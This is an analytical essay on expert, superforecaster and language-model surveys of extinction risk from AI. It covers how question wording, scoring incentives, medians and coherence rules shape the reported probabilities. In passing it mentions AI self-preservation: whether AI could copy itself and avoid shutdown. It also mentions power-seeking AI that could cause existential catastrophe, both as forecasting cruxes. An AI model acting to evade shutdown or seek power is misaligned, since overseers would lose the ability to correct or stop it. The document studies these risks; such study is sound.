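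Converting the answers into a timeline also adds an assumption. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to them before averaging. Because a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, it can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that such machines will never arrive, and it will tend to overstate the probability that person gives for distant dates.

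People may also find it harder to give values for fixed probabilities. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,479 people to forecast quantities such as oil prices by giving a value that the result had a 5% chance of falling below, another for 25%, and so on up to 95%. It excluded 72 people whose values were in the wrong order on at least two of the ten questions. Such a person might give a 5% chance of a price below $70 but a 25% chance of one below $60.

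### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of the milestone made an even larger difference to researchers' dates. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do every task and also about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions covered what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and excluded cases where being human is itself an advantage, as it is for jury members.

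| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. Instead, researchers put it 69 years later. The gap between the two 50% dates has been more than sixty years in all three surveys since 2016.

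Grace and her co-authors do not know why the two questions got different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may have pictured physical work only when they thought of occupations, or may have considered adoption despite being told not to. People can also reasonably think that a job is more than a set of tasks.

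The dates given a 10% probability for the two milestones are only ten years apart, so the choice of milestone matters more for extinction by the end of the century than for extinction soon. If reaching either milestone carries a 30% chance of extinction, and extinction would follow without delay, the dates for tasks imply at least a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with less than 15% for the dates for occupations.

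### Rewards for accuracy

Forecasting tournaments try to get careful and honest answers by rewarding accuracy. A common method is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence is p and she reports r, the penalty she expects is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Her expected penalty is smallest when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is 10%, for example, her expected penalty is 0.09 if she reports 10% and 0.10 if she reports zero.

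If the event is extinction, the first half of the formula drops out, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The only possible penalty is r², in futures where humanity survives, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would report zero whatever she believed. Distant horizons further weaken the incentive to report honestly, since few people now forecasting for 2100 will be alive to receive their scores.

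*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes testing forecasters partly on how well they predict one another. In its main method, reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two separate groups, and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The organiser can pay them as soon as all the forecasts are in.

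Scoring forecasters on whether their answers match could reward them for agreeing on any number. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win only if their answers match. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three choose the same answer, even zero, none of them can gain by changing it alone. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and the other two know that somebody does, they must do it too in order to match her.

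The argument assumes that people who work hard on the question expect one another to reach the same answer. For extinction from AI, they have good reason to expect otherwise. In a later project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, forecasters spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the worried and sceptical groups still ended at about 25% and 0.1%. A forecaster who expects such disagreement has a reason to report a number other than her credence. If she believes 25% but expects the other group's median to be 1%, she should report 1% if she cares only about the prize. If she cares equally about the prize and the truth, under the model in *Reciprocal Scoring* she would report the average, 13%.

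Karger and his co-authors respond that forecasters have little reason to expect bias in others when everyone involved has a strong record. But those records come from questions that could be checked within a few years, and they don't show who is biased about extinction. The same paper discusses forecasters who ignore private information because the other group won't have it, who put in little effort, or who coordinate with a friend in the other group. Its remedies include large teams, anonymity and prizes for good explanations.

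Rewarding forecasters for matching a panel of superforecasters worked well in an experiment on questions with checkable answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and share prices for the end of that month. Karger and his co-authors told one group that prizes would go to the people closest to the true outcomes, another that prizes would go to those closest to the panel, and a third that prizes would be awarded at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a measure that used each person's full range of values, the group rewarded for true outcomes did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel. The superforecasters' answers were a good guide to the truth because superforecasters are good at such questions, but nobody has been able to check whether they are good at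 forecasting extinction.

### When a predicted vote becomes a probability

A question worded so that forecasts could be scored also led to a reporting error in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It gave them descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally misreported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

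A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure of a win. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal illustrates the difference with an imaginary panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of the panel's 57 members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of those two numbers weighted by their probabilities, which is about 21 members, or 37% of the panel.

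Suppose someone with the same view of her colleagues answers 23%. She already expects 13 of the 57 members, or 23%, to choose "rapid" even if progress is slow, so her credence in rapid progress must be practically zero. Someone who expects every member to judge correctly would also answer 23% if her credence were 23%. Someone certain of rapid progress could give the same answer if she thought most of her colleagues would refuse to admit it. A reader can't recover the panelists' credences from their answers without knowing what the panelists think of one another.

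The panelists may not have answered the question as written, either. The scenarios ran to three and a half pages and did not end with a reminder of the question, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. So some of the answers are probably ordinary probabilities and others are predictions of a vote, and nobody can tell which are which.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem first. After discussions with titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the question's design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, while the institute can count votes and reward the forecasters who predicted them. He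 also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence.

titotal accepted both points but wanted the panel to be asked directly for the probability of each scenario, with separate questions about the vote for scoring. The direct question would have no objective answer to score, but it would at least ask for the experts' own credences. In a later wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes, the institute asked panelists for their timelines to a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

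## What surveys report and what their answers imply together

Unlike most public warnings, surveys can give a probability for a defined event, sometimes within a stated period. A few also ask the same people when they expect AGI to arrive. But the published results are mostly medians, and a calculation that is valid for one person's beliefs can give a wrong answer when applied to a group's medians.

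### The surveys of 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, its three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, about catastrophic risk. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts of an AI-linked catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

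The rapid scenario is close to "AGI by 2030", so the 10% is nearly the probability of catastrophe given early AGI. Extinction always meets the panel's definition of catastrophe, so no panelist can consistently give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe. The experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 in that scenario should therefore be at most 10%.

Both sets of figures are conditional forecasts. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress and no more dangerous than rapid progress, the median expert's overall probability for 2100 is between 2% and 10%. Someone who adopted both medians and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would get 4%. The panel's experts have also agreed to answer surveys for three years, and people willing to do that may take AI's effects more seriously than their colleagues.

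The same panelists gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, and Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported that all 24 risks had more than a 5% likelihood of catastrophic harm. These estimates don't set a minimum for the probability of extinction. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

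A survey from February 2026 gave much higher figures for a different event. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

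The safety leaders also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033, and answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight of them gave a year for a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

Their 25% covers more than extinction and includes every cause, not only AI. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another was thinking mostly of events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Selection matters even more here than in LEAP, because people who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and people who don't expect AGI until the next century have less reason to. One critic of the survey guessed that the group the organisers invited represents about 30% of the thinking on existential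 risk and AI safety.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest prices to 13% at the highest. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, but raised the upper end of the range it gave.

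The models agree so closely partly because they learned from much of the same text. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, further shaped by the models' training, and he adds that a model's outputs are not beliefs. The 241 answers therefore add very little to the human evidence, and without a date they can't be compared with a timeline.

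In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes a similar complaint about human experts, arguing that pooling their forecasts turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Averaging helps when people make independent errors, because the errors partly cancel, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. This is a good reason not to treat a survey median as a measurement of the risk, though the median can still be evidence of what people believe.

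### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

Kauk took his question from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0 to 70%. Another 655 answered the same question limited to the next 100 years, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

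Newspapers reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the question also covered disempowerment, so the researchers' median for extinction alone could be anything from 0 to 5%. Grace concedes that extinction may account for only a small part of the figure, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

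Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and worried people may have been more likely to take part. Grace points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Grace also notes that researchers who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond but gave higher risks, so their underrepresentation would lower the result. This is good evidence that the median isn't explained by worried researchers responding more often. The mean is less secure because it depends heavily on the highest answers. Sarma and colleagues mention that expert surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could make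 the survey's AGI dates too early.

How respondents are recruited can change the answer far more than this. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard talk, asking almost the same question. The median answer was already in the 40 to 60% band before the talk began, and about an hour of talk and discussion moved it to the 60 to 80% band. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two gave a lower one.

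The team repeated the researcher survey in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026. That month, the creator of a Manifold prediction market on the survey's next median, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for the results. In November, Kauk still used the 2023 answers for comparison.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Neither result measures how likely researchers think extinction is, because a researcher who puts the probability at 1% and one who puts it at 40% could both want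 to slow down.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, defined its event more strictly. Its 169 forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports medians for 2100 of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. Shendruk reports that individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0 to about 75%.

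The tournament's forecasters worked in teams for months and wrote out their reasons, so their answers are more considered than most survey responses. Those who best predicted other people's forecasts also tended to give lower risks. The median among the top fifth was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were in the top fifth. This would support the low numbers if people who are good at predicting their colleagues are also good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar offers another explanation, which is that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters.

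### Medians and means

The researchers' mean of 16.2% is more than three times their median because some answers are very high and none can be below zero. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. Someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right, and has no other evidence, should adopt the mean, because it weights every answer equally, including the very high ones. If she suspects that many of the high answers are careless, or that worried people were more likely to respond, she has a reason to prefer the median.

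Mean answers can also be inconsistent in ways that the medians don't show. In the 2023 survey, respondents assumed that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five long-run effects. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. Without that assumption, the mean for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 16.2%. A person who held both averages would have to think an AI catastrophe more likely if such machines never exist than if they do. If she gave them an 80% chance of existing, she would have to put the chance of catastrophe without them at 45%.

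Hardly anyone believes that. Having to split 100% among five outcomes probably led people to give less to the worst one. Both medians are 5%, so a reader who saw only the medians would miss the problem.

### Yearly rates

Forecasts for several dates show when people expect the danger. The table gives the median forecasts from LEAP and the tournament, with the yearly hazard rates those forecasts would imply if one person held all three. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI.

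| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate, 2031 to 2050 | Yearly rate, 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, rapid progress: catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress: catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 2022 AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| 2022 AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
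| 2022 superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 2022 superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |

With rapid progress, the LEAP experts' rate is also about 0.2% a year from mid-2026 to the end of 2030. It stays at that level until 2050, then halves. This doesn't fit the view that the danger peaks when AI overtakes people and is mostly over a few years later. In the rapid scenario, AI reaches the level of the best humans by 2030, yet nine of the ten percentage points of risk fall after that date, five of them after 2050. The median answers therefore fit a long delay between human-level AI and catastrophe, or a danger that persists for decades. An analyst who assumed that catastrophe follows AGI at once or not at all would badly overstate these experts' short-term forecasts.

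The superforecasters' rate for extinction is almost five times as high after 2050 as in the two decades before, while the 2022 AI experts' rate falls a little. The two groups therefore differ much more about the near future than about the whole century. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their median for extinction by 2100 is only eight times as high.

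The table also suggests that forecasts depend heavily on which experts an organiser recruits. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave the catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of progress. Four years later, the LEAP experts gave it 10% assuming rapid progress, even though AI had advanced enormously in the meantime. Some experts may have become less worried, but it is at least as likely that the institute asked a different sort of expert.

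### Combining the safety leaders' dates and risks

A person who holds both of the safety leaders' medians gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2033, and extinction or disempowerment a 25% chance by 2100. The rules of probability alone allow that person to put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by the end of 2033 anywhere from 0 to 25%, even if only AGI could cause either one.

The maximum falls to 12.5% if all the risk comes from AGI, AGI is practically certain to arrive by 2100, and AGI that arrives by 2033 is no more dangerous than AGI that arrives later. At most half of the 25% then comes from AGI that arrives by 2033, and some of those catastrophes may happen years after it arrives. On the same assumptions, a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 gives a maximum of about 6% for that date. If she thinks early AGI is more dangerous, with a 40% risk if it arrives by 2033 and 10% if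 it arrives later, her total for the century is still 25%, but the maximum for 2033 rises to 20%.

At the 12.5% maximum, the yearly rate would average about 1.7% until the end of 2033 and 0.2% for the rest of the century. The safety leaders' medians are therefore consistent with an early peak, which is missing from the LEAP experts' answers, but they don't imply one. The 12.5% is also an upper limit for extinction alone, but the probability of extinction could be far lower, because the leaders may have assigned most of their 25% to disempowerment.

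The figures above combine the median date with the median risk, but there may be no respondent who gave both answers. The next table shows two invented groups of three people. In each group, the median chance of AGI by 2033 is 50% and the median risk by 2100 is 25%. Each person's maximum for 2033 is their chance of AGI by 2033 multiplied by their risk by 2100, under the same assumptions that gave 12.5%.

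| Chance of AGI by 2033 | Group A: risk by 2100 | Group A: maximum by 2033 | Group B: risk by 2100 | Group B: maximum by 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| **Median: 50%** | **25%** | **4.5%** | **25%** | **22.5%** |

Multiplying the medians gives 12.5% for both groups, but the median person's actual maximum is 4.5% in group A and 22.5% in group B. Because both groups would have the same published medians, an analyst can't tell them apart without each respondent's answers to both questions. With those, she can multiply each person's two answers and then take the median of the products.

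The Forecasting Research Institute did the equivalent for LEAP to estimate how much of all catastrophic risk its experts attribute to AI. It divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median. With rapid progress, AI's share was 67%. Dividing the separate medians for 2100, 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, happens to give the same answer, but the two methods can give different results.

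Means are a little easier to combine, because the mean of the individual products depends only on the two means, the spread of the answers and the correlation between them. Among the safety leaders, the organisers reported a correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and risk, so those who expect AGI sooner tend to give higher risks. Their mean risk was 34%. If their mean chance of AGI by 2033 was about 50%, multiplying gives 17%. If those chances also had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and a correlation of 0.25 with risk, the mean of the products would be about 18.5%. A correlation this weak makes little difference to the average, but the median person's figure is still unknown.

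### Disagreement about dates or about danger

Two people can give different probabilities of extinction by 2100 because they expect AGI at different times or because they disagree about what it would do. Among the safety leaders, the correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates is −0.25, so dates account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates. With 59 respondents, the data are also just about compatible with no relationship.

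The 2100 horizon is part of the reason. Every leader gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, which would leave more than half a century for a catastrophe before 2100. If AGI is the only danger, the most optimistic respondent, who put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, must think AGI has at most a 10% chance of causing one by 2100 if it arrives by then. The most pessimistic respondent gave 95%, which implies a chance of at least 95% on the same condition. Differences in their AGI dates could not account for this gap. Those dates would matter much more for a horizon of 2035.

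The 2022 tournament allows a rougher comparison between groups. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, the median probability of extinction by 2100 under that assumption was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among 23 experts. During the tournament, the same participants had given medians of 0.225% and 2% for extinction from AI. Assuming AGI therefore narrows the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, but most of the disagreement remains.

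The two sets of answers aren't quite comparable, however, because the later question asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%, so assuming AGI may have raised their estimate by much less than the fourfold increase Hadshar reports. For the same reason, dividing 0.225% by 1% doesn't show that superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance.

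In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute investigated the disagreement by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and argument. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Yet the worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

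If only AI that powerful could cause the catastrophe, these medians imply that, once such AI arrives, the chance of it doing so by 2100 is 23% according to the worried group and 0.13% according to the sceptics. Their estimates of the danger differ about 170-fold, although they nearly agree on how likely such AI is to arrive.

The institute also asked about a more demanding milestone, which was when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Suppose a worried participant gives displacement by 2100 an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 2%. If the catastrophe requires displacement, their forecasts of 20% and 0.12% imply that its probability given displacement is 25% for the worried participant and 6% for the sceptic. They would then differ fortyfold about the chance of displacement but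 only about fourfold about the danger if it happens. Whether the two sides disagree about dates or danger therefore depends largely on which milestone the dates refer to.

Their answers about the next thousand years support this second reading. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. The sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the period, while the worried group put most of its probability before 2100. But the groups also disagreed about how dangerous AI would be. They differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

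Little of this disagreement is likely to be settled soon. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

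*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar exercise with eight superforecasters. It scored each question by how much the answer would be expected to change a forecast of extinction from AI by 2100, with 100% for a question as informative as knowing the outcome. The question of whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response scored 6.3%, and the question of whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. A low score can mean either that the forecasters already felt sure of the answer or that it would not change their minds. Either way, news about the arrival of human-level AI would barely change these superforecasters' estimates of extinction.

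## Testing a set of beliefs for consistency

Published medians don't always show how one person's beliefs fit together, but anyone who has given several probabilities can test whether they are coherent. A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, meaning that there is some way of dividing 100% among all the possible futures that matches every number in the set. A person can test this without knowing how dangerous AI is or waiting to see what happens.

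### Rules for beliefs held at the same time

The first step is to write down each belief as an event, a time horizon, a condition and a probability. This resolves many apparent contradictions. For example, Nora can give extinction both 30% and 9% if the 30% is for extinction at any time, assuming AGI arrives, and the 9% is for extinction by the end of 2036. The next step is to check the numbers against these rules.

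| Rule | Numbers that break it | Why they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility add up to 100% | Extinction by 2100: 15%. Survival to 2100: 90% | They add up to 105% |
| A longer horizon cannot have a lower probability | Extinction by 2036: 12%. By 2050: 8% | If everyone is dead by 2036, everyone is dead by 2050 |
| A narrower event cannot be likelier than a broader one that contains it | Extinction: 2%. Death of over 95% of people: 1% | Extinction includes the death of over 95% |
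| Extinction caused by AI cannot be likelier than extinction from any cause | From AI: 10%. From any cause: 6% | AI is one of the causes |
| Arrival, danger and delay must reproduce the total | AGI by 2036: 60%. Such AGI ever causes extinction: 30%. AGI causes extinction by 2036: 20% | 60% × 30% is 18%, and a delay can only lower it |
| An overall probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones | Extinction if there is a pause: 10%. If there is no pause: 30%. Overall: 5% | The average must lie between 10% and 30% |

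The figures for extinction and the death of over 95% of people come from the forecasting site Metaculus, which once gave both for the year 2100. They could be consistent if humanity might die out because people stopped having children, with nobody killed, but that would have to account for at least half of the 2% chance of extinction. Each figure also combined many people's forecasts, and different people may have answered each question, so the figures could conflict even if every forecaster was consistent.

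Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains that two claims can never be more likely to be true together than either is alone, yet individuals sometimes judge the combination to be more likely. For example, "A company loses control of its AI and everyone dies by 2040" may sound more plausible than "everyone dies by 2040", perhaps because it describes how the deaths could happen.

The rule about causes also sets an upper limit. Someone who gives 10% to extinction from AI and 1% to extinction from everything else can't give more than 11% to extinction from any cause.

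The rule about arrival, danger and delay tests the most beliefs at once. Suppose Nora gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and, if it does, a 30% chance of ever killing everyone. If she thinks such an extinction has a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2036, her probability of extinction from AI by that date should be 9%. An answer of 20% would be inconsistent whatever delay she assumes, because 60% of 30% is only 18%, unless she thinks weaker AI accounts for the rest. An answer of 3% could be consistent, but only if she thinks the chance of such an extinction happening by that date is at most one in six, which she may not accept once she sees it.

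Joe Carlsmith found a conflict of this kind in his own numbers. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that AI systems advanced enough to cause one would exist by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8%, so he was about 92% confident that humanity would avoid such a catastrophe if those systems existed. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he realised soon after publishing the report that he would not feel that safe facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. His two published numbers were consistent with each other but conflicted with this third belief, which he hadn't written down, and he more than doubled the 5% estimate.

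### When different people answer different questions

Answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers appear to break the rule that a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The median answer was 10% for the question about losing control of advanced AI, but only 5% for the broader question about AI advances.

But Grace and colleagues asked different random groups the two questions, and a single probability can't break any of the rules. A researcher who answered 10% to the question about control might have answered 10% or more for AI advances in general if they had asked her that too.

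The gap does mean that some researchers would probably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions, though nobody can tell which ones. Because the survey assigned the questions at random, the groups should have held similar beliefs. If every researcher would have given the broader event at least as high a probability as the narrower one, the broader event's median should have been at least as high too, apart from chance differences between the groups. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since the 2022 survey found the same two medians.

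The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged only from 41% to 51% across the survey's three versions of the question, so different answers from about one researcher in ten could be enough to double the median.

Testing whether an individual's beliefs are consistent requires asking that person several related questions. The survey did this to a limited extent, because respondents also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines came to outperform people at every task. An analyst with the raw data could compare a person's two answers, but would have to assume how likely that person thinks such machines are.

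### Expecting to change your mind

The rules of probability also limit what people should expect of their own future credences. Suppose Nora gives 10% to extinction by 2036, but expects her estimate to average 15% after next year's news. She should raise her number now until it equals the average she expects. This assumes that she trusts her future self to weigh the evidence sensibly. Carlsmith's exception is a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that she'll think a crash more likely once she is on the plane but has no reason to think so now.

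Nora can still think that her credence is more likely to rise than to fall. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace in which you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign after one mile will say so. You think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. At the one-mile point, there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% and a 20% chance that it will drop to zero, so the average is still 8%. Similarly, somebody who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe should expect to get somewhat more worried as it approaches, and to relax later if all goes well.

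How much more worried someone can expect to become depends on their starting point. Suppose there is a chance q that their credence of p will grow x-fold. Their average future credence is then at least q × x × p. This can't be more than p, so q can't be more than 1/x. Nobody should therefore think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

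The limit is very strict for tiny credences. Carlsmith applies it to an estimate by David Thorstad, who at one point put the probability of doom from AI at one in five million. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that it will ever rise to 0.2%. The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom, so someone at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that their credence will ever drop to 99%.

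A practical way to apply the test is to imagine a likely piece of future evidence. In 2023 Carlsmith used the example of GPT-6, then a hypothetical OpenAI model. Suppose a person was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their probability of doom should already have been 42%. If they said 10% instead, they were inconsistent. Even if they would have dropped to zero after a disappointing GPT-6, they should have said 40%, which is 80% of 50%.

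The test works only if the event stays the same. "Extinction within ten years" covers different years depending on when it is said, so a person can consistently expect their credence in it to rise. For example, someone might give a 10% chance to extinction by the end of 2036 and expect a hazard rate of 10% a year for the decade after that. If she is alive at the end of 2036 and has learned nothing else, she will then give a 63% chance to extinction within ten years. To compare Evan Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" with something he says in 2030, a listener would need his 2030 credence in extinction by September 2036.

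### How much a credence should move

A credence can also swing too much, even without an overall trend. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures this by squaring each change in a person's credence and adding up the squares. If the person will eventually learn the answer, she should expect a total of p(1 − p), where p is her starting credence. For a starting credence of 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

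In the simplest case, the answer arrives all at once. The credence has a 90% chance of falling from 10% to zero, which adds 0.01 to the total, and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, which adds 0.81. The average total is 0.09. If the news arrives in small pieces, the total varies more from case to case, but its average is the same. After extinction, nobody would be left to record the jump to 100%, so when the answer arrives all at once, people could only observe a total of 0.01.

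Suppose a person's credence in extinction by 2036 goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, and up to 30% again. Each change is 0.2, which gives 0.04 when squared, so the total is 0.12. That's already above 0.09, and from 30% she should expect another 0.21 before the question is settled.

But 0.09 is an average, so a consistent person will sometimes exceed it. By the 1/x limit, a rise from 10% to 30% has a probability of at most one third. A fall from 30% to 10% has a probability of at most seven ninths, because it raises her credence in survival from 70% to 90%. Multiplying the limits for the three changes gives about 9%. She should have thought this sequence unlikely, so it is suspicious, but it doesn't prove she handled the evidence badly.

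Augenblick and Rabin's own limit for a single sequence is far more lenient. From a starting credence of 10%, a consistent person has at most a 5% chance of a total above 1.64. Exceeding that total would take 42 swings between 10% and 30%. They expect the true threshold to be lower, because their proof allows for the worst possible case.

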